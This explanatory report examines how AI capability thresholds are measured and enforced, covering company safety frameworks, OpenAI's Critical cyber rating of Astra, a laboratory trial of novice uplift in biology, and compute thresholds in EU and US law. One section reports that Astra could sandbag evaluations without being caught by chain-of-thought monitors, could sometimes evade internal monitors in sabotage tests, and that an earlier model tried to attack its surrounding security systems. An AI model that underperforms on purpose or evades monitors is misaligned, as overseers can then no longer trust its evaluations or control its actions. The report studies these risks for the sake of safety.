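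Companies can also consider competitors' models when choosing safeguards. Google can consider similarly capable public models with weaker protections when it judges whether its own risk is acceptable. OpenAI can adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival.

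Anthropic last revised its higher weapons threshold in May 2026. In March 2025, the equivalent threshold covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. A model now meets the threshold only if it can replace expertise that a small number of people have ("e.g., hundreds"), so it could help such a programme a great deal without meeting the threshold.

Google's tracked level is a modest example of obligations that increase with capability. A model that reaches this level needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk. At the critical level, Google must also provide a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

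### From the wording to a measurement

OpenAI begins with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to signal that the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as work by outside experts or a laboratory study. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model has not crossed. The group applies "holistic judgment", and the company's leaders make the final decision. Errors that lower a score are therefore more dangerous than errors that raise it, because a low score can end the inquiry without the extra scrutiny that a high score brings.

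Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to warn it when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These thresholds act as a guard band that allows for error in the tests and progress between them. Google can raise an alert threshold after a model trips it, if a closer look shows that the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but it makes the width of the band depend partly on the same judgement whose errors the band should guard against. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

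In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests could miss new risks. It instead required an argument that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Its risk reports now have to state whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

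OpenAI's assessment of Astra, released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra, is unusually well documented. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for rating the model Critical in cybersecurity, a rating the company had not given any model before.

OpenAI began with automated benchmarks. One of them, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, a browser component that runs the code on web pages, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, the possibility that the answers were in the model's training data, so it built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less computation. During the test it also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about, which memorised answers could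 hardly explain.

Experts then led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In each case, Astra found flaws and combined them into a working attack.

OpenAI describes no human trial for the Critical threshold, and it hardly needed one. That threshold concerns what a model can do "without human intervention", so the model's own performance is direct evidence. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns what a novice can do with a model's help, which the model's answers show only indirectly.

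The final step was to judge all the evidence together. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the published expert tests cover one browser and one operating system. It is reasonable to generalize from two difficult targets to many, and doing so wrongly would lead to too much caution. But a company that wanted the lower rating could have judged that the same evidence fell short of "many". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeated the finding when the model came out on 3 September.

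### Safeguards before a proven crossing

On 7 August, almost four weeks before the release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks afterwards. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and announced the Critical finding on 1 September. It expected the new safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced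 cyber abilities.

The timing matters because the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model is Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company had put new safeguards in place by the time it made the formal finding, so the finding did not halt development. The dates may reflect only how long the tests took, but a developer that chooses when to make a finding also controls when its strictest rule takes effect.

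In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, a package of safeguards mainly against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls the doubt left by its quick biology tests a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to get a firmer answer, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept the safeguards on, developed more accurate classifiers (automatic filters that block dangerous content) and judged the burden reasonable. It now treats the package as a minimum for later models.

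On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also amended its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely through a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting round the safeguards) than through theft. The argument is plausible, but the amendment loosened the security requirement just before Anthropic activated it later that month.

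OpenAI also prepared early in biology. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High, and that it was increasing its safety testing to reduce the risk of "novice uplift".

"Cannot rule out" works like a guard band whose width depends on the uncertainty of the test. Suppose safeguards apply unless a test shows with 95% confidence that a model is below the cutoff:

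width of the band = 1.645 × standard error of measurement

With the standard error of 5 points used earlier, the band is about 8 points wide. A model exactly at the cutoff avoids the safeguards 5% of the time, while a model 10 points below it, which doesn't need them, is subject to them 36% of the time. If the standard error falls to 3 points, the band narrows to 5 points, and the model 10 points below the cutoff is subject to the safeguards 5% of the time. Developers therefore benefit from improving their tests, but also from understating the tests' uncertainty. The rule also doesn't protect against a bias shared by all the tests.

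### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Laboratory trials come closer than question-and-answer tests to what a biological threshold describes. The largest public trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether large language models help novices do practical laboratory work.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request. The models came from Anthropic, Google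 DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological questions. The assessors who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

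The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance of some benefit at 85.5%. This estimate uses more of the data than the main outcome, but it deserves less weight than an analysis planned in advance.

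Participants found the models less useful than benchmark scores might suggest. Those with and without access to the models both rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials for another task. Over the eight weeks, people with access came to see the models as less helpful, while people without access increasingly believed they were missing out.

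### Why "no significant difference" does not clear a model

Chance could easily produce a result that is not statistically significant if the models made no difference, but it could also do so if they made a large one. If language models truly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial with groups of this size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the effect using the researchers' test at the usual 5% level.

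To show that a model is *below* a threshold, a developer has to decide how much help would count as significant, and then show that the whole plausible range of the model's effect lies below that amount. The trial's interval for the main outcome runs from a fall of three quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times. If a doubling counts as significant help, the trial doesn't establish whether the model is below the threshold.

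Much larger trials could resolve this question. If both groups again succeeded about 6.6% of the time, each would need roughly 230 people to bring the upper end of the interval down to 2, and about 660 to bring it down to 1.5. Trials of easier tasks would need fewer people but would provide less evidence about the whole process.

Even a precise result would apply only to the models, participants and time limit in the trial. The models dated from mid-2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Few participants in either group finished within eight weeks, but a determined group might work for longer or pick its most able members. However, the participants had a well-stocked laboratory, which many would-be attackers would lack. The trial also used a safe substitute for the real task, so even a large effect would not have proved that novices could build a weapon.

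The trial is still evidence against some stronger claims. The upper limit of 2.62 in the pooled analysis makes a tenfold improvement on a typical task very unlikely for those models and users. The trial also shows that a model's performance on biology questions can differ greatly from a novice's success in the lab. Applying the results to OpenAI's threshold is further complicated by a difference in baselines. The control group had the internet of 2025 without chatbots, while OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools of 2021.

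### Outside views of Mythos Preview

In cybersecurity, outsiders can test models more quickly, but they still disagree with developers and with one another. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as a "leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. This is one of the company's best-known restrictions, but its policy had no cyber threshold that required it.

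Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploiting flaws was large and real.

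Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding software flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and with that much effort earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thought the practical gain in discovery might mainly be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

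One way for a model to meet OpenAI's High level is to automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. An examiner who looks mainly at exploitation could place a model above that threshold, while another who looks at discovery could find the evidence weak.

Some of the disagreement had simpler causes. Anthropic had produced an early version of Mythos Preview and a stronger one, which it released in April. Some sceptics were relying on results from the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum, so the difference between them barely showed. In the first case the examiners had rated different models under one name, and in the second their instrument could not separate the two models, so neither problem counts as poor inter-rater reliability in the usual sense.

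The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a "step up" over earlier ones, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. These findings are compatible because a model can improve greatly against weak targets while its ability against strong ones remains unknown. Only the second finding would bear directly on OpenAI's Critical threshold, which specifies hardened targets.

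### The developer chooses the effort

Disability examiners worry that claimants will exaggerate, while the main worry in AI testing is weak elicitation. The developer decides how hard to try to elicit capabilities, how long to test and often who else may test.

OpenAI tries to test a model at its highest settings with the best available tools, and treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what users might later achieve. Google notes that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that its evaluations have to be conservative. Neither approach measures how far users could still exceed the test results.

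In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It thought there was only a small risk that this had seriously lowered the results, and it began tracking such gaps. Disclosing the mistake was better than staying silent, but Anthropic was assessing the importance of its own mistake.

Evaluators often test a model without its safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may score as if it did not know the answer, even though a jailbreak or a stolen copy could later reveal it. OpenAI therefore uses versions that almost never refuse, and Hong and colleagues ran their trial without the companies' biology classifiers. US veterans' disability ratings raise a similar question about whether to rate a condition with or without medication. For an AI threshold, the test without safeguards measures the capability, and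 a separate test with them on measures the remaining risk.

Outside testing is another remedy, but it has limits. OpenAI plans to involve third parties in capability tests "when available and feasible" for models that it thinks need deeper study. Anthropic requires its external reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and to be free to publish their disagreements. However, Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust. As with Mythos Preview, an outside result is also of little use unless the examiner knows which version of the model it describes.

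### Models that underperform or recognise a test

A model can also deliberately lower its own score, which researchers call sandbagging. This can lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that the model has not reached a threshold. Sandbagging matters little when the model gets a high score, since a model that breaks into a hardened browser has shown that it can.

OpenAI tested whether it would notice a model underperforming on purpose. The GPT-6 Astra card reports that Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could underperform in evaluations without being detected by systems that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. They therefore show that Astra can hide underperformance,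 but don't establish that it would choose to without being told.

The same card warns about evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI counts cases in which a model writes about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, so the count misses any such thoughts the model doesn't write down. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. A lower count could therefore mean that a model thinks less about being tested or only that it writes less about it.

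This uncertainty also applies to good results. OpenAI built tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Both results measure misbehaviour rather than sandbagging, but they would look better than they should if Astra recognised the tests more often than Sol did.

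On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Even 100 tests without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of 3% in situations like those tested. They put no upper limit on the failure rate in situations that the model can tell apart from the tests.

When sandbagging is a concern, OpenAI's framework requires either an elicitation method that overcomes it or a conservative upper estimate of what the model could have scored. The second option resembles "cannot rule out", since doubt about the score counts against the developer. The Astra results make the first option harder to verify. A developer can test an elicitation method by instructing a model to underperform and checking whether the method recovers the missing ability. Success would be useful evidence, although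 a model that underperformed without instructions might do so differently.

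## Training-compute thresholds in EU and US law

The assessments of Astra, Mythos Preview and Anthropic's research speed all ultimately relied on someone's judgement. European and American lawmakers have mostly avoided that problem by basing thresholds on training compute, which a developer can count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

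### What the three laws count

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, compares the three laws. New York adopted California's two numerical tests in March 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | Above $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Above $500 million a year |
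| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish a safety framework, send risk assessments to the state, report critical incidents | Similar duties on transparency, frameworks and incidents |

California requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Developers must also update their frameworks every year and protect whistleblowers, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

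In all three places, developers calculate their own training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. The first uses the hardware. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The second uses the model's design. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text, so a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

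The training-compute total includes more than the first training run. The EU treats everything the developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model. California counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

The EU and California compute totals could differ for a distilled model, a small model that learns from the outputs of a larger one. The Commission adds the larger model's compute when it decides whether the small model is a general-purpose model at all, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). California's definition has no explicit rule on distillation.

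A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for it under EU law. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, this usually happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure and the model already carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

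### Rebuttal and designation in the EU

The EU's AI Act targets models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, but the model's provider (the Act's term for the developer that puts a model on the market) can try to prove otherwise.

Because companies reserve computing power months ahead, the Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total during training.

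A provider that wants to contest the classification sends its arguments with the notification, and can include actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the model's design. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safeguards don't help, because the Commission considers a dangerous model with good safeguards to be a model with systemic risk. The duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it tells the provider, but it can reverse the decision if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong.

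The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The power to designate matters because, until the Commission adopts further tests, providers have to notify it only on the basis of compute. A highly capable model trained on 8 × 10^24 operations can meet the Act's definition without anyone having to report it.

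The presumption should become easier to rebut as a model ages, because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. It also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained on 1.2 × 10^25 operations might have matched the best models in 2023, but in late 2026 its provider could probably show that it is well behind the leading ones.

### Disputes in California and New York

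California has no procedure for rebuttal or designation. A model trained on 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model and one trained on 9 × 10^25 is not, regardless of how well either performs. A dispute could only be about the operation count, the company's revenue or the meaning of the definition, and it would probably reach a court only if the state's Attorney General sued. New York uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, so a dispute there would be about much the same things.

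The California legislature considered a more flexible law. To meet opponents' concerns, the bill's sponsors removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who is covered, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped independent audits planned from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the state's Department of Technology now recommends updates each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

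No regulator appears to have published a decision on a contested classification under any of the three laws, so it's hard to know how the EU's "manifestly" standard will work in practice.

### How reliable is a compute count?

A developer has records of its chips and training runs, so its count of training compute should be quite accurate. Even with a typical error as large as 20%, few models would be borderline. If a model's true total is 8 × 10^24 operations, about 11% of estimates would land above the EU threshold. At 5 × 10^24, fewer than one in ten thousand would.

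Surprisingly, this error is not much smaller in proportion than the error in the estimates of Anthropic's research speed. On a logarithmic scale, 20% is a standard deviation of 0.18, and the range of 1.3 to 3 around the acceleration estimate gave 0.21. The difference is in how widely the true values vary. Training compute ranges over many powers of ten, whereas a developer's acceleration is unlikely to be far outside 1 to 3. If the true totals are spread evenly (in logarithms) from 10^24 to 10^26, and the true accelerations from 1 to 3, then

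reliability of the compute count = 1.77 ÷ (1.77 + 0.03) = 0.98

reliability of the acceleration estimate = 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05) ≈ 0.69

The second number in each bracket is the error variance. Compute suits a bright-line threshold partly because most models are far from the cutoff.

A compute threshold avoids some of the problems with capability tests. Evaluators don't have to elicit an operation count from the model, and the model can't lower it by underperforming. But a developer knows the total in advance, so it can avoid a 10^26 threshold without falsifying anything by planning a run that stops at 9.5 × 10^25 operations. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold makes this less attractive there, while California has no such deterrent.

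Outsiders have to infer the total from prices, speeds and guesses about hardware, so their estimates are much less reliable than developers' counts. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models on about 3 × 10^26 operations. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov considered how the total could be four times lower. Anthropic might have used a more precise number format, in which chips perform fewer operations per second, run its chips less efficiently than assumed, or trained on less text per parameter. The two totals fall on opposite sides of California's threshold, so a regulator checking a developer's count needs the developer's records.

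### Frontier models under 10^26

Nesov was responding to a 4 December 2026 disclosure by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, on fewer than 10^26 operations, and that many used "considerably less". He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in capabilities. backslashN relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so it covers roughly the compute counted under California law.

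Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are therefore not frontier models under California's definition. The company is probably still covered, because some of its models may be larger. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10^26 operations. But a competitor with equally efficient methods and no model above that threshold would have no duties under the law, whatever its models could do.

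All of these models could still be above the EU's threshold. Kaplan's "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 5 × 10^25, which is above it, or 5 × 10^24, which is below it.

### How fast the threshold drifts

A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability each year, because developers learn to do more with the same number of operations. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, then after *t* years it takes

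10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

The training compute needed for the same capability falls to 10^25 operations when 6^*t* = 10, which takes 1.29 years, or about 15 and a half months. After 16 months, a model with that capability needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

The result depends heavily on the rate. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold yearly gain in its example of a normal year, which would give lawmakers an extra ten months:

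| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 1.0 × 10^24 |

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that took 10^25 operations then would take about 1.5 × 10^23 in December 2026. That is close to 10^23, the level at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose.

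The sixfold rate may not hold for smaller training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements work better in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If much of the measured progress comes from such improvements, it helps the largest developers more than anyone trying to match them with a small cluster, and capabilities will move below the thresholds more slowly than the table suggests.

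If compute thresholds are meant to guard against a fixed danger, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, they have to fall as efficiency improves. If they are meant to supervise only the leading models, as the EU's definition implies, they may have to rise as training runs get bigger. Rijo reports that Epoch AI had counted 33 public models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 operations by June 2025. If the threshold stays at 10^25, it will cover more and more models that are no longer advanced and miss some efficient ones. The Commission can change the figure without a new act of parliament, and it can also add benchmarks.

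### The case for a crude filter

Supporters of compute thresholds defend them as practical and don't claim that compute measures danger. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but says it is a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. A company with ten employees can work out that its training compute is a thousand times below the threshold without running any dangerous-capability tests. Companies near the threshold can estimate their compute before training, when a regulator can still ask for better security, whereas capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test.

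The alternatives to compute thresholds are also getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Compute has equal units, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has them, so a ten-point gain at one level need not mean the same as a ten-point gain at another.

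California's revenue test also protects small companies. The legislature introduced it at $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, according to a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis, and later raised it to $500 million. However, the law, California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

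This is a good defence of a first filter, which can be crude if someone later corrects its mistakes. The EU has procedures for correcting mistakes in both directions. California has only the annual recommendations and the legislature. Kaplan's disclosure came a little over fourteen months after the governor signed the law.

### The case against

Critics can accept that compute is a reliable measure and still argue that it is losing validity, because it measures what went into a model, not what the model can do. The drift calculation and Kaplan's disclosure both support them. The problem also extends beyond the three laws. BackslashN calls the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, because a dangerous model might soon need only a cluster too small to monitor. Nesov is less pessimistic, arguing that if a leading model took 3 × 10^26 operations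 and new methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26, and the strongest models take more.

Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But this refers to all the computing power a company has for experiments, which a count of one model's training compute doesn't measure. A developer could run thousands of experiments, each far below 10^26 operations, and use what it learned to train a very capable model that also stayed below that threshold.

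Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. More efficient pretraining lowers the loss, so a limit on loss would not drift as a compute threshold does. Kaplan welcomed the idea but sees drawbacks to using loss. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, which California's compute count includes, and companies would have to measure it on the same text for their results to be comparable.

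### After a model crosses the threshold

Because California's law relies on each developer's own framework, crossing a compute threshold mostly means that a developer must make the judgements described in the previous sections. The law therefore uses training compute, which can be measured reliably, to decide which developers must make these unreliable judgements. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. Workers' compensation laws that adopt a medical association's rating guide also rely on a private standard, but all the insurers use the same one.

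The EU relies on a Code of Practice, and developers who sign it are presumed to comply. The Code names the stages at which they must disclose information but leaves much of the content to them, which Martino Lena (2026) complains about in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. One of the paper's examples is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as successes when testing what it could do. That choice is cautious, but another developer could choose the opposite.

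Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, request corrective measures, and fine a provider that failed to notify it of a model above the threshold. It therefore doesn't have to accept a developer's account of a model's compute or capability, although Martino Lena doubts that access alone is enough when developers still define the terms.

California may go further. In September 2026, according to State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the governor signed a law creating a system to certify independent organisations to review AI models. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing both during training and before release, and gain the power to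 order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, a trigger that would depend more on how a company develops its models than on how many operations it uses.

### Proposals in Congress

The United States had no comparable federal law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on another AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

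*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

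The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, comes closest to a capability trigger. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models against federal standards before use, including internal use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". A bound on capabilities would have the same problem as Anthropic's acceleration threshold, where the result depended on the baseline and the choice of benchmark. A bound on inputs could be set in compute, which would be much easier to check, but the same limit would allow more capable models as training became more efficient. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, developers would by then need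 about a fifteenth of the compute to reach the same capability.

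## Swiss disability pensions: examiner disagreement and the end of steps

A psychiatrist may estimate that a depressed bookkeeper could still manage 60% of a full-time job, but nobody can check that figure the way a regulator with access to a developer's records can check a count of training operations. In Switzerland such estimates largely determine who receives a disability pension and how much it pays. Until the end of 2021, the pension rose in four steps with the degree of disability. For new pensions since January 2022, every percentage point of disability from 40 to 70 changes the payment. Swiss researchers had by then measured how far psychiatrists disagree, so we can compare both schedules with the error in the ratings.

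### From work capacity to a degree of invalidity

Swiss disability insurance rates lost earning power and pays according to the resulting "degree of invalidity":

degree of invalidity = (income without the disability − income still possible) ÷ income without the disability

Officials use the claimant's actual wages where they can. For a claimant without a job, they take a wage from national statistics and multiply it by the share of normal work the person could still do. A doctor determines that share and must allow for extra breaks, limits on lifting, slower work and anything else with a medical cause, according to *Rentensystem und Invaliditätsgradbemessung* (2021), a background paper from the Federal Social Insurance Office (BSV). Other methods apply to people who would run a household or work part-time if they were healthy.

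BSV's *IV* (2026) gives the example of an electrician who earned 78,000 francs a year and now has a work capacity of 60%. The statistical wage is 75,195 francs. Officials multiply it by 0.6, then take off 10% because people with disabilities tend to earn less than the statistics suggest. The result is 40,605 francs, which is 37,395 francs less than the electrician earned before. That loss is 48% of the earlier wage, so the degree of invalidity is 48%.

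If the doctor had put the electrician's capacity at 70%, the degree of disability would have been 39%. Pensions start at 40%, so the electrician would have received no pension.

### Four psychiatrists, one claimant

Psychiatrists' estimates matter a great deal in this system because mental illness accounts for about half of all new pensions. Swiss surveys had found serious concern about their reports, especially that they didn't link what the experts observed to the capacity they assigned. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies, RELY 1 and RELY 2, that tested a more structured method.

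The method starts with an interview about the claimant's job and what they can and cannot do at work. The psychiatrist then rates a list of mental functions and work-related abilities, and finally estimates work capacity from 0 to 100%, once for the last job and once for alternative work that suits the claimant's limitations. Insurers use the second figure to calculate benefits. The researchers wrote descriptions of typical alternative jobs so that all the psychiatrists would have the same demands in mind.

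In both studies, one psychiatrist interviewed each real claimant on video, three others watched the recording and read a summary of the medical file, and all four gave independent ratings. RELY 1 had 19 psychiatrists and 30 claimants. Administrative changes in the insurance system stalled it, and on average 404 days passed between a psychiatrist's training and the ratings. RELY 2 had 35 psychiatrists and 40 claimants, 15 of whom were seen in recordings from RELY 1. Its organisers doubled the hours of training, practised the rating rules with the psychiatrists and cut the delay to 41 days.

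| Work capacity in alternative work | RELY 1 | RELY 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation (95% interval) | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.60) | 0.44 (0.25 to 0.59) |
| Standard error of measurement | 24.6 points | 19.4 points |
| Pairs of ratings within 25 points | 61.6% | 73.6% |
| Patients with ratings of both 0% and 100% | 5 of 30 | 0 of 40 |

An earlier survey asked about 600 Swiss psychiatrists, lawyers, judges and insurers how much two experts' ratings of the same person could acceptably differ. Three quarters of the psychiatrists set the limit at 25 points or lower, and three quarters of the lawyers, judges and insurers set it at 20 or lower. For 95% of pairs of ratings to fall within 25 points of each other, the standard error would have to be about 9 points. In RELY 2 it was more than twice that, so 95% of pairs fall within 54 points of each other.

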